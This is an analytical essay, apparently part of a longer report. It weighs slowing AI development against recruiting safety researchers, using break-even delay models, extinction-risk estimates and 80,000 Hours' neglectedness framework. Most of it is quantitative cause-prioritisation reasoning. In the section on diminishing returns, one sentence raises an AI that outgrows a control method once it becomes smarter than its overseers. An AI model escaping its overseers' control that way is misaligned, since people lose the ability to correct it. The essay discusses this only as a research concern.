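Suppose that faster economic growth doubles the number of researchers in both fields. Capabilities research then takes 12.5 years and safety research takes 17.5, so safety research finishes five years too late. If slower growth halves the number of researchers in both fields instead, capabilities research takes 35 years and safety research takes 25, so safety research finishes ten years early. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on safety research having the longer chain of steps. If capabilities research had the longer chain,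 faster growth would favour safety. Yudkowsky offered his view as a best guess and gave no data for it.

The claim also weakens the case for recruiting. In the model, doubling only the number of safety researchers saves 2.5 years, and no number of recruits can bring the time below 15 years. A delay allows more time for the steps that recruits cannot shorten, which matters when comparing the value of one more researcher with that of a delay. Yudkowsky wrote that he wished he had more time and would prefer unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

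He anticipated the reply that growth also brings more money and more geniuses to safety research. He agreed that it does, but said it also brings more of both to the rest of AI, where they are easier to use.

Commenters pointed out that economic growth is a poor stand-in for technological progress. Research is such a small part of the world economy that other influences on it can easily outweigh the effect of growth. A cold war between the United States and China, for instance, would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. One participant thought that high growth with total peace would be much better than the opposite, because companies seemed more likely than a nation at war to settle for AI that serves as a tool. Another asked whether cutting American military spending should therefore be a goal for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with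 their money and time.

In a note added to the post, Yudkowsky explained that deliberately slowing the world economy was unlikely to be the best use of effective altruists' resources, because it would probably have "very small marginal effects" and "many such courses are risky". He was asking whether a good person should take or avoid chances to help growth when they came up anyway. He had several ideas for raising growth, including a network of robotic electric cars, but felt some reluctance to promote them because he thought they would make everyone worse off if they worked.

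In 2008 Yudkowsky objected that a slowdown needs too many people to cooperate. In 2013 he objected that one person's efforts would change too little, which is much closer to the neglectedness argument. But his 2013 objection was about slowing the whole world economy, which is far larger than AI research and which most people have good reasons to want to grow. One participant in the thread suggested reducing science funding instead and leaving growth intact. Slowing only AI research would be narrower still, and Yudkowsky did not estimate in his note what one person could achieve that way.

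## One more researcher against a small delay: the comparison worked out

Someone started a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum because they found it strange that people worried about AI did not discuss slowing it down. One commenter replied that, with the same resources, it looked "at least hundreds of times more effective to address safety" than to change the speed of progress in AI software.

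The commenter's main reason was that AI research was orders of magnitude larger than safety research, so a given effort would change safety research far more.

The commenter also doubted that slowing AI would make the world safer. Each year without powerful AI is another year in which some other disaster could happen, and powerful AI might help prevent it. Slower software research would also give hardware more time to improve, so AI would have more computing power when it arrived, and the change might be more disruptive. If the odds are 60:40 that slowing AI is better than speeding it up, and the possible harm is as large as the possible good, the expected value of slowing AI is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of what it would be if slowing were certain to help.

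Several people in the thread also feared making enemies. One wrote that AI researchers were much more powerful than supporters of AI safety. According to this participant, some researchers thought safety was stupid but did not mind it, and others thought it important but wanted to continue AI research. Both groups might turn against safety supporters if they thought the supporters were trying to stop their work. The participant compared publicly proposing a slowdown to calling for the overthrow of a totalitarian regime and ending up in a gulag.

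The commenter who had made the numerical comparison found the analogy needlessly offensive, since the families of some AI researchers may have fled the Soviet Union. The commenter saw AI researchers as smart people who knew how much good their work could do and were wary of uninformed hostility to technology, such as the campaigns against vaccines. The commenter also expected them to be the ones who would solve the problems of AI safety.

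Another participant remarked that anyone trying to slow AI research would not say so on a public forum. If so, the shortage of early public arguments for slowing AI is only weak evidence that nobody favoured it.

The commenter's preference for research was common at the time. According to *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a blog post by someone who had asked whether AI safety needed public outreach, most people in the field thought only research was useful for now and even outreach to elites should wait. Respondents said there was little to ask of policymakers because nobody yet knew how to make AI safe. They also worried that regulation would hold back only the more ethical developers. The blogger found these answers plausible but still thought better coordination among the main developers was a policy goal worth pursuing.

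### The break-even delay

Nobody in the thread calculated how long a delay would have to be to do as much good as one more researcher. A simple model made for this report gives an answer.

Suppose n people do safety research and AGI is T years away. They will do nT researcher-years of work before AGI arrives. One more researcher who works for the whole period adds T. If AGI arrives later by a fraction d of the remaining time, the n researchers work for another dT years, which adds ndT. The delay and the extra researcher add the same amount when ndT = T, so the break-even delay is d = 1/n.

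By Muehlhauser's count, there were at most five safety researchers. With five, the break-even delay is 20 percent of the remaining time, or 9.6 years for someone in 2012 who expected AGI in 2060. Five people working for another 9.6 years do 48 researcher-years of work, the same as one recruit who works from 2012 to 2060. Recruiting one researcher would therefore have been better than delaying AGI by five years. If AGI had been due in 2032, the break-even delay would have been four years, because the recruit would have had less time to work.

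Diminishing returns do not change this result if only the total amount of safety work matters. The recruit and the break-even delay both raise the total from 240 researcher-years to 288, so they reduce the risk equally, however much the extra 48 researcher-years achieve. Diminishing returns are a reason to prefer a nearly empty field to a crowded one, but not to prefer a recruit to a delay, because a delay also adds work to the nearly empty field.

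However, if safety research is as hard to divide among many people as Yudkowsky thought, the total is not all that matters. One way to model this is to assume that the work done each year grows as the square root of n, so four times as many people do only twice as much. The break-even delay is then √(1 + 1/n) − 1. For five researchers, that is about 9.5 percent, or 4.6 years. If extra researchers contributed nothing, even a one-day delay would be better than any number of recruits.

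The break-even delay also shrinks as the field grows. The table assumes that AGI is 48 years away.

| Safety researchers | Break-even delay if work grows in proportion to n | Break-even delay if work grows as the square root of n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 20 | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 50 | about 1 year | about 6 months |

The answer therefore depends on who counts as a safety researcher. The forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that the usual figures omit relevant research by academics outside the effective altruist community. Counting these academics raises n and lowers the break-even delay.

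The calculation so far is for a safety field of constant size. If the field instead grows from five people in 2012 to 50 in 2060, a one-year delay adds 50 researcher-years, slightly more than the 48 contributed by someone recruited in 2012. Even in 2012, a donor who expected the field to grow tenfold would have had reason to value a one-year delay about as highly as one more recruit.

This depends on why the field grows. If people join because they have read the arguments, they will probably join at about the same time whether or not AI is delayed. If they join because AI systems have become impressive, slowing AI in 2012 also makes them join later. The extra year then comes while the field still has five members, and the break-even delay goes back to 9.6 years.

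Some years may also be worth more than others. Carl Shulman, Salamon's former collaborator, told 80,000 Hours that having two years rather than two months for certain safety tasks could make an enormous difference once AI can automate its own improvement. If a year of work at that stage is worth ten earlier years, a delay of about one year then is worth as much as the recruit in the original example, assuming the field stays at five people.

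The model also overstates how much a recruit adds. Few people work for 48 years, new researchers need training, and some take a place that another person would have filled. If recruiting someone adds only 20 researcher-years, a four-year delay is enough to match it. But none of these corrections makes a delay of a few days as valuable as a recruit.

### Removing researchers one by one

One person could delay AGI by roughly a few days by leaving capabilities research. Suppose N people do such research and the speed of progress is proportional to their number. If AGI is T years away and one of them leaves for good without being replaced, it takes about T/N years longer. In that time, n safety researchers do nT/N more researcher-years of work, which is n/N of the T researcher-years that a new safety researcher would add.

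With five safety researchers and 7,000 capabilities researchers (the membership of the IEEE society), n/N is 1/1,400. One capabilities researcher's departure delays AGI by about two and a half days in 48 years. About 1,170 capabilities researchers, a sixth of the field, would have to leave to match the effect of one safety recruit.

The commenter's doubt about whether slowing AI helps reduces the value of a departure to a fifth of what it was, so a departure is worth 1/7,000 as much as a recruit. The claim of "at least hundreds of times" is therefore cautious. It holds even if the capabilities field is taken to be only the thousand or so members of the ACM's AI group, because a recruit is then worth about a thousand departures.

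The claim fails if we count only people working directly on AGI and there are 70 of them. One departure then delays AGI by about eight months and is worth 1/14 of a recruit, or 1/70 after the same discount. The departure of an unusually able researcher is also worth more. If 70 of the 7,000 do half the work, losing one of them is worth about 1/28 of a recruit before any discount.

In the model, moving a capabilities researcher into safety research is worth 1 + 1/1,400 recruits. Nearly all of that benefit comes from gaining a safety researcher rather than losing a capabilities researcher. This supports a suggestion in the thread to build alliances with AI researchers and get them to care about safety.

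In the model, hostility could also outweigh the benefit of a delay. A one-month delay gives five safety researchers five more months of work between them. Scaring off one person who would otherwise have worked on safety until 2060 loses 576 months of work. A campaign that achieves a one-month delay therefore reduces the expected amount of safety work if it has more than about a 1 percent chance of losing one such recruit. The participants gave no evidence of how likely that was.

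All these ratios hold only if people slow AI by removing one researcher at a time. A law applies to all 7,000 researchers at once, and an agreement between laboratories covers everyone they employ. How hard it is to pass a law depends on voters, companies and governments, and does not double when the number of researchers doubles. The ratio of 1 to 1,400 therefore doesn't show how valuable it is to try to pass a law.

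Even so, a campaign for a law in 2012 would have had trouble adding as much safety research as recruitment. If 20 people spent 48 years campaigning for a treaty and had a 10 percent chance of delaying AGI by ten years, the expected delay would be one year. With a constant field of five safety researchers, that would add five researcher-years. If the campaigners had done safety research instead, they would have added 960, or 192 times as much. The number of capabilities researchers does not affect this result. Research adds more because there are so few safety researchers to use the extra time. If 50 were working by the end, the campaign would add 50 researcher-years, and research would add about 19 times as much.

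### Nine million dollars or a hundred million

One participant in the thread thought the enormous size of AI research might be a reason to slow it, because even a slight change in the field's norms could greatly narrow the gap between general AI research and safety research. The participant supposed that the same effort could either raise safety spending from $1 million to $10 million or cut general AI spending from $10 billion to $9.9 billion. The cut would narrow the gap by $100 million, and the increase by only $9 million. But the participant was unsure whether the absolute difference mattered more than the proportions.

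We can settle this with the same model, using dollars in place of people. Suppose reaching AGI takes a fixed total C of spending on capabilities research, and people spend c a year on capabilities and s a year on safety. AGI arrives after C/c years, and by then they have spent sC/c on safety. Since C is fixed, total safety spending depends on the ratio of s to c.

Raising safety spending from $1 million to $10 million a year multiplies the total spent on safety before advanced AI arrives by ten. Slowing capabilities research helps only by giving safety researchers longer to spend their small budget, so cutting capabilities spending by 1 percent, or $100 million a year, increases that total by about 1 percent. Giving safety research another $10,000 a year would do about as much. Matching the tenfold increase would require cutting capabilities spending from $10 billion to $1 billion a year.

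So the participant's cut is by far the weaker option. The increase adds about 900 times as much safety spending as the cut, but the difference in benefit may be smaller. If every doubling of total safety spending brings the same gain (logarithmic returns), the increase does about 230 times as much good.

Another participant warned that research sometimes achieves little until it passes a threshold, so returns can increase instead of diminish. With 48 years to go, safety spending totals $48 million without either change, about $48.5 million with the cut and $480 million with the increase. If success requires $48.2 million, either change is enough, and if it requires $1 billion, neither is. So if more safety work never does harm, a threshold can make the cut as good as the increase, but not better.

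The comparison assumes that the same effort could achieve either change. Suitable researchers were scarce, so a tenfold rise in safety funding might not have produced ten times as much research. The participant also imagined slowing AI by spreading norms of caution, which could lead AI researchers to do safety work themselves. If the $100 million moved from capabilities to safety instead of disappearing, safety spending would rise from $1 million to $101 million. Someone else on the forum suggested a similar transfer of national security funding from AI development to safety research.

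### Would a delay reduce the risk?

At odds of 60:40, a delay is worth a fifth as much, so the break-even delay becomes five times as long. For five researchers and AGI in 2060, it rises from 9.6 years to 48, which would put AGI in 2108. But the commenter gave those odds as an example, not as an estimate.

In GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, Nick Beckstead tried in 2015 to work out whether faster AI would raise or lower the total risk of human extinction. He used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, organised by the Future of Humanity Institute, where he had once worked. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, with 5 percentage points of that coming from advanced AI.

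Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.16 points a year. He assumed that safely developed AI would make those other risks negligible from then on, so developing it a year earlier would avoid about 0.16 points of other risk. To cancel that gain, the risk from AI would have to rise from 5 points to about 5.16, an increase of 3.29 percent. If AI arrived five years earlier, the increase would have to be about 16 percent.

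The model does not include an estimate of how much one less year of preparation would increase the risk from AI, but Beckstead gave an example. If 20 more years of research would halve that risk, from 5 points to 2.5, each year removes 0.125 points on average. That is less than the 0.16 points of other risk for each year of waiting, so speeding up AI would make extinction slightly less likely.

The example's result depends heavily on how the benefit is spread over the 20 years, as Beckstead acknowledged. If each year of research instead removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, halving the risk in 20 years requires removing 3.4 percent a year. That is 0.17 percentage points in the first year, slightly more than the other risks add. A one-year delay then makes extinction less likely, even though the 20 years and the total benefit are unchanged.

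Beckstead also varied the ratio between the risk from AI and all other risks. The last column of the table extends his example by giving the break-even point between speeding up and slowing down, measured in years of research needed to halve the risk from AI and assuming the benefit is spread evenly. If halving the risk takes fewer years, a delay reduces the total risk.

| Risk from AI compared with all other risks | Rise in AI risk that cancels a one-year speed-up | Years to halve AI risk at which speed makes no difference |
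|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11.76% | about 4 |
| 5 to 14, as in the survey | 3.29% | about 15 |
| Equal | 1.18% | about 43 |
| Three times | 0.39% | about 128 |
| Ten times | 0.12% | 425 |

People who consider AI much more dangerous than everything else therefore have little reason to hurry towards it. Brian Tomasik, who commented on the post, put his own ratio at close to ten and concluded that, under the model, speeding up AI was still a bad idea. He added that people who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness should oppose speeding it up even if this made extinction less likely. Advanced AI would probably colonise space, and he thought it plausible that this would increase suffering.

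Combining the survey figures with the break-even model gives a rough estimate of the value of a one-year delay in 2012. With five safety researchers and 48 years to go, an extra year adds 2.1 percent to the total amount of safety work. If doubling that work halves the risk from AI, the extra year lowers that risk by about 0.10 percentage points, less than the 0.16 points of other risk it adds. If the field instead grows steadily from five people to 50, the extra year lowers AI risk by about 0.18 points, and the delay is just worthwhile. Adding one researcher to a field that otherwise stays at five lowers AI risk by about 0.83 points without prolonging exposure to other dangers.

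These numbers give only a rough sense of scale. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey and guessed that its participants were unusually worried about catastrophe. The 5 percent for AI presumably already included their views about when it would arrive and how well people would have prepared. Other limits that he listed concern the structure of the model:

- Other risks will not be spread evenly over the century. If AI arrives in 2050 and a dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward does nothing to reduce the risk from nanotechnology.
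- AI may not remove the other risks. It might do much more against biological weapons than against nuclear ones.
- Years of preparation may differ in value. Work may be more effective when AI is further along, or preparation may already have reached the point where an extra year hardly matters.
- The model covers only extinction, and leaves out other disasters and benefits.
- The speed of progress may affect which country or company builds advanced AI first, and how careful it is.

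The speed of progress could also affect how much hardware is available when AI arrives, as the commenter in the forum thread also pointed out. This is a reason not to slow software alone, since a surplus of computing power could build up in the meantime. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner. Slowing chip improvements should therefore delay AI without creating that surplus.

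Beckstead's point about who gets there first makes it hard to assign one set of odds to every slowdown. In later comments on the forum, Shulman argued that a slowdown by the United States alone would narrow its lead over China. A smaller lead leaves less time for safety when AI becomes very powerful. A country with a two-year lead could test its AI for up to two years before its rival caught up. If it had used one year on a pause while its AI was still fairly harmless, it would have only one left for the stage Shulman thought mattered most.

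An agreement between governments would not have this drawback if it held. Shulman compared the two cases to nuclear weapons, where he favours agreements to reduce arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He thinks a slowdown's chance of doing good depends heavily on who takes part and when it happens. Someone might think a pause by one country is more likely to do harm than good, but that an agreed pause has much better odds. If a delay has a 90% chance of doing good and a 10% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, it keeps four fifths of its value, and the break-even delay for five researchers is 12 years instead of 48.

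Safety research can also do harm. *When is AI safety research harmful*, another forum post, points out that making AI do what people want also makes it more capable, so companies are more likely to release it. If safety is very hard, they may release systems that they wrongly believe to be safe. The post suggests that highly theoretical research probably adds more than experimental research, because fewer people would have done it anyway. Since recruiting carries this risk too, applying the 60:40 discount only to slowdowns exaggerates the advantage of recruiting. At odds of 80:20 that safety research helps, again with equal stakes, a recruit keeps three fifths of the full value, and the doubt about slowing AI lowers the value of a delay relative to a recruit by a factor of three instead of five.

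## How effective altruists turned neglectedness into a formula

People who wanted to do good with their money or careers had to compare AI with problems such as malaria and factory farming before asking how best to reduce AI risk. Over several years, effective altruists built a formula for such comparisons, with neglectedness as one of its three factors.

The formula grew out of a change in what GiveWell's staff looked for. They began with the best charities. At GiveWell Labs, which later became the foundation Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving, they moved on to the best projects and then the best causes. In Open Philanthropy's *Strategic cause selection*, they guessed that how much good philanthropists do depends mostly on which cause they choose, and that philanthropists think less critically about this choice than about any other step. They came to judge causes by their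 importance, tractability and crowdedness.

An early 80,000 Hours list, *Which cause is most effective?*, scored causes from 1 to 5 on similar criteria. Global catastrophic risks, which included AGI, got 4 for importance, 2 for tractability and 5 for being uncrowded, while global health got 2, 5 and 3. Catastrophic risks scored low on tractability because nobody could be sure which actions would reduce them, and some research might even help people discover dangerous technologies.

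80,000 Hours warned that the marks did not correspond to any scale. Readers could see that catastrophic risks were more important and less crowded than global health but harder to do anything about. They could not tell which cause ranked higher overall.

### Three fractions that multiply

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* solved this by defining the three factors so that they multiply to give the quantity a donor cares about:

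- Scale = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar.

Solvability is defined per percentage increase in resources, but donors give dollars, so neglectedness, the last fraction, has to convert dollars into a percentage increase. If people already spend R dollars a year on a problem, one more dollar is an increase of 100/R percent, so a problem with a tenth of the funding is ten times as neglected.

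According to Coefficient Giving, for example, cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis, but cancer research gets about 100 times as much money, over $80 billion a year compared with $800 million. If deaths measure the scale and a 1 percent increase in funding solves the same share of either problem, an extra dollar for tuberculosis research does 100/8, or 12.5, times as much good as one for cancer research.

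Solvability was the last factor to get a quantitative definition. 80,000 Hours had scored it by qualitative judgement until 2017, when *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* redefined it as the share of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it.

80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying very large and very small numbers. A problem gets 8 points for neglectedness if people spend $10 million a year on it, and 6 if they spend $100 million. It gets 4 points for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 1 percent of it, and 6 if it would solve 10 percent.

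The formula is true by algebra, whatever the returns to extra work are, so it cannot by itself justify a preference for neglected problems. If small fields were always less solvable by exactly as much as they were more neglected, an extra dollar would do as much good in a large field as in a small one. To justify the preference, one must also assume that a 1 percent increase in resources achieves roughly as much in a small field as in a large one.

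### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the main argument for that claim. He was interested in problems whose difficulty nobody knows even roughly, such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics and producing a machine superintelligence. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate the cost.

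*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts from complete ignorance about how much work a problem needs. Someone in that position should not favour any particular scale, such as tens of researcher-years over thousands, which implies a power law for the probability of each level of difficulty. Taking into account that an amount of work R₀ has already failed to solve the problem gives a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the problem remains unsolved after a total amount of work R is (R₀/R)^α. The number α determines how likely the problem is to be extremely hard.

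If α is 0.1 and people have done 50 researcher-years of work on a problem, the chance that they solve it by the time they reach 100 is 1 − 2^(−0.1), or 6.7 percent. By 200 researcher-years it is 12.9 percent. The second doubling takes twice as much work as the first and adds almost the same amount to the chance of success, so returns are roughly logarithmic. If α is 1, the chances are 50 and 75 percent, and the second doubling adds only half as much as the first. The logarithmic approximation therefore becomes less accurate as α grows. Cotton-Barratt saw no obvious way to derive α from first principles, but suggested estimating it from a broad class of problems that people had already solved.

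A simpler version treats every order of magnitude within a plausible range as equally likely. If the problem needs between a and b researcher-years, the chance that R researcher-years are enough is ln(R/a) / ln(b/a). With a range from 10 to a million, each doubling within the range adds 6 percentage points to that chance, whether the total rises from 20 researcher-years to 40 or from 200,000 to 400,000.

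Cotton-Barratt extended the argument to fields of research, which contain many problems. He expected the benefits from a field to be proportional to the logarithm of the resources invested, plus a constant. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) limited this to fields whose problems are one-off and unlike each other, and cited data on drug approvals, historical research progress, quality of life and experience curves, which track how costs fall as an industry produces more. Most of this evidence comes from established fields with enough output to measure, so it is weaker support for a curve that starts with five people working on a problem nobody has solved.

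Cotton-Barratt (2014) used this argument in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* to derive a formula for the expected benefit per dollar of research. The formula resembles the three-factor one that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours used, and it gave tractability a mathematical meaning. 80,000 Hours developed its framework with staff at Cotton-Barratt's institute and considers logarithmic returns the most likely pattern.

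### The sixth researcher and the 1,101st

With logarithmic returns, the value of going from n researchers to n + 1 is proportional to ln((n + 1)/n). A sixth safety researcher adds ln(6/5) = 0.182, while the 1,101st adds ln(1,101/1,100) = 0.0009, about 200 times less. Doubling the number of researchers adds ln 2 = 0.693, so if each doubling solves 1 percent of the problem, the sixth researcher solves about 0.26 percent of it and the 1,101st about 0.0013 percent.

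The factor of 200 depends heavily on the assumption that the value of the work grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. If it grew with the square root instead, the sixth researcher would add only 14 times as much as the 1,101st. Differences in talent could easily outweigh a gap of that size. 80,000 Hours notes that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median.

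The figures also hold only if the field stays the same size after the recruit joins. If a recruit works from 2012 until 2060 while the rest of the field grows steadily from five people to 50, the others do 1,320 researcher-years of work and the recruit adds 48. The recruit's contribution is then ln(1,368/1,320), or about 0.036, a fifth of what it would have been in a field that stayed at five. Anyone who expected many others to join should therefore have valued the sixth researcher much less than a calculation based on the head count at the time would imply. 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general method for dealing with future effort, but suggests considering the trend in resources as well as their current level.

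### What AI risk scored

80,000 Hours published its first profile of AI risk in April 2016. Its announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, described the work as mostly neglected, with funding "well under $10 million a year". According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the assumptions 80,000 Hours used that year made AI over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries.

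In a revised profile, *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, Wiblin (2017) gave AI risk 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. Wiblin based the scale score on an estimated 1 to 10 percent chance that machine intelligence would cause a serious catastrophe within 100 years. The neglectedness score was based on annual funding of about $10 million, and the solvability score on a guess that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1 percent.

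Wiblin expected rapid early progress because so few people had looked for the easiest and most useful discoveries, but he acknowledged that nobody knew how hard the problem was. Funding had risen from $3 million in 2015 to an expected $9 million in 2017, which by itself lowers the neglectedness score by about one point.

In a later summary, posted as a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone at 80,000 Hours put the risk at about 10 percent and funding at about $100 million a year, while the estimate for a doubling was still 1 percent. The reply included no scores, so the table converts its figures with the 2017 rubric. The last column assumes logarithmic returns and takes 3.2 percent as the midpoint of Wiblin's range on a logarithmic scale.

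| | Risk of catastrophe | Annual funding | Risk removed by a doubling | Total score | Reduction in risk from an extra $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 profile | 1 to 10% | $10 million | about 1% of it | 15 + 8 + 4 = 27 | 0.0043 percentage points |
| Later summary | about 10% | $100 million | about 1% of it | 16 + 6 + 4 = 26 | 0.0014 percentage points |

Funding grew tenfold, but the total fell by only one point because the estimated risk had risen. 80,000 Hours regards a difference of three points or less as a close call, so the two totals are effectively the same. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, up from fewer than 100 in the 2017 profile, but still places the risks from advanced AI at the top.

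An extra dollar and an extra person can also differ in value even when funding and staffing levels give the same neglectedness score. In 2017, $10 million and 100 full-time staff each scored 8 points, but Wiblin reported that technical research had a surplus of funding and a shortage of people able to do it. Another $100,000 was then worth less than another researcher, much as it had been at the Singularity Institute in 2011.

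### From scores to lives

These figures can be used to estimate the effect of funding a single organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each around 2015. Suppose a donor had doubled MIRI's budget in 2017 and its work was as useful as the field's average. On the profile's figures, the extra $1 million a year would have cut the risk by 0.0043 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill seven billion people, that is about 300,000 lives, or one for every $3.30.

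That assumes a single year of extra funding is enough. The framework measures neglectedness by annual spending but does not specify how long a doubling must last to solve its share of the problem. If the donor has to keep paying until AGI arrives in 2050, the total cost is $33 million and the cost per life saved rises to about $110. This is still over 40 times better than the $5,000 Lewis used for global health charities, but the unstated assumption about how long the funding lasts changes the answer by a factor of 33.

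Salamon's 2009 estimate of eight lives per dollar was 26 times more favourable than the cheaper of these figures. The formula makes it easier to see where such numbers come from and to argue about each input. It does not make the inputs more reliable, and GiveWell's objection to taking very rough estimates at face value applies to all of these estimates. 80,000 Hours tells readers to take the scores with "a lot of salt". Its scores suggest that working on some problems is 10,000 times more effective than working on others, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

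Open Philanthropy applied the same three criteria to AI but did not multiply them. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post with the same title as the foundation's earlier investigation, Karnofsky judged the importance extremely high, the neglectedness high and the tractability reasonable. In 2012 he had argued that the Singularity Institute might be making things worse.

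Karnofsky had long considered the cause important and neglected, but tractability had been his biggest reservation. He used to think that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early technical work would probably be useless. By 2016 he saw at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Conversations about open technical problems had also persuaded him that there was useful work to do however long transformative AI took to arrive. Even if none of that work proved useful, he thought that paying for it could help a field grow, and that philanthropists were well placed to support such slow growth.

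### Nothing until the end

Critics have disputed the assumption of diminishing returns. According to *Against neglectedness*, the framework does not apply to causes where progress does little good until the separate pieces of work are combined at the end. AI safety could be one of them. A method that keeps an AI under control only until it becomes smarter than its overseers might not prevent a catastrophe.

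80,000 Hours replies that both theory and evidence support diminishing returns as the norm across problem areas. It says returns might increase at very small scales, but it is unsure even of that, because the first people to work on a problem also find out how promising it is. It thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations.

Cotton-Barratt's model gives a better answer, because it also assumes that work on a single problem does no good until someone solves it. The returns are logarithmic only in expectation, since nobody knows how much work the problem needs. Suppose AI safety needs between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Five researchers would do 240 researcher-years by 2060. A sixth would raise the total to 288 and the chance of success by 2 percentage points, so the recruit is valuable even though the work is all or nothing.

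The objection succeeds when people know the threshold is far away. The Global Priorities Project version of Cotton-Barratt's article describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that predictably takes 1,000 units of work. Fewer than 1,000 units cannot complete the task, so returns at the start are not even approximately logarithmic. Covid-19 vaccines were a real example. Nobody had spent anything on them when the disease appeared, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have paid for billions of doses.

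If AI safety needs at least 1,000 researcher-years, adding a sixth researcher to a field that would otherwise stay at five does nothing for the chance of success. In a field that grows to 50, the same recruit adds about 0.8 percentage points, because the others bring the total past 1,000. With a high threshold, an early recruit is therefore valuable only if many others follow, whereas growth usually makes an early recruit less valuable.

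*Against neglectedness* also objects that neglectedness matters only because returns diminish, yet the heuristic ignores how steeply they do. The formula can account for this in principle. With square-root returns, doubling a large field achieves more than doubling a small one, so the large field scores higher on solvability. But someone who looks only at neglectedness will miss this and overrate the small field. The essay concludes that even a brief investigation of a problem is much better evidence than the number of people working on it. This seems right, and a head count is most useful for deciding what to investigate.

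### Empty for a good reason

A field may also be empty because nobody can make progress in it. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. Its example is ageing, which causes almost two thirds of ill health worldwide. Few institutes try to prevent the physical causes of ageing, partly because many scientists believe this is very hard.

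A problem may be neglected for bad reasons, such as people not caring about those who would benefit. 80,000 Hours thinks society greatly undervalues future generations, so a donor who values them more can expect to find good opportunities that others have missed. It also suggests asking whether markets or governments would solve the problem anyway, and whether the field is new or falls between two disciplines. By most of these tests, AI safety in 2012 looked neglected for bad reasons, similar to those Bostrom gave in 2002 for the neglect of existential risks.

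Under these scores, someone must be very pessimistic about a neglected problem to reject it for a crowded one that is otherwise equal. A problem with 10 full-time staff gets 10 points for neglectedness and one with 10,000 gets 4, so the smaller field starts with a thousandfold advantage. A 90 percent chance that the smaller field is hopeless cuts that advantage to a hundredfold, and it would take a 99.9 percent chance to remove it. Few people could justify that much confidence about a problem hardly anyone had tried to solve.

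Thomas Kwa (2022) made a more general argument for the same asymmetry in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. He imagined someone who grants that one cause is 300 times larger than another but replies that the larger cause might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa considered this a very strong claim because it implies that the smaller cause is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the larger cause. 80,000 Hours' rubrics allow scale to vary by eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness by six and solvability by four, but Kwa thought solvability varies by only two or three among the problems people usually analyse.

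The simpler version of Cotton-Barratt's model suggests that ignorance about a problem's difficulty cannot by itself make the problem nearly hopeless. If the plausible difficulty spans k orders of magnitude, each doubling of resources within that range solves ln 2 / (k ln 10) of the problem, or about 30/k percent. A span of three orders of magnitude gives 10 percent per doubling, and a span of ten still gives 3 percent.

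It cannot easily explain the score for AI risk either. To get 1 percent per doubling, the difficulty would have to span 30 orders of magnitude. The estimate makes more sense if it includes other doubts. Someone might expect each doubling to solve 10 percent of the technical problem but see only a one in ten chance that this research decides whether a catastrophe happens. Developers might ignore the results or might have solved the problem without help. Kwa's argument does not remove these doubts. It also does not cover Karnofsky's fear in 2012 that the work could be harmful, because harmful work has negative solvability, which no logarithm of a positive number can represent.

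### One score for the whole problem

People usually apply the formula to problems and then choose how to work on them. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* says that effective altruists first rate causes on the three factors, then look for good interventions within the most promising ones. It quotes a warning that many ways of trying to do good within highly ranked causes are not very effective. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* lists a critical essay by Michael Dickens (2016) whose title refers to cases "when importance / neglectedness / tractability doesn't apply".

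People can also use the formula to score interventions. In an introductory guide, 80,000 Hours says that readers who have already chosen an area can use the same steps to compare projects within it, such as research into malaria or HIV. Someone could have compared safety research and slowing AI in the same way.

The main framework texts did not assess slowing AI separately. Wiblin gave the whole problem one score. He recommended technical research, research on strategy and policy, and indirect help such as publicity. He warned that careless policy work or advocacy could start an arms race or discredit the field, but he did not include slowing AI among the options. The foundation's early investigation, now on Coefficient Giving's site, listed technical research, research in law, ethics, economics and policy, and education as possible interventions.

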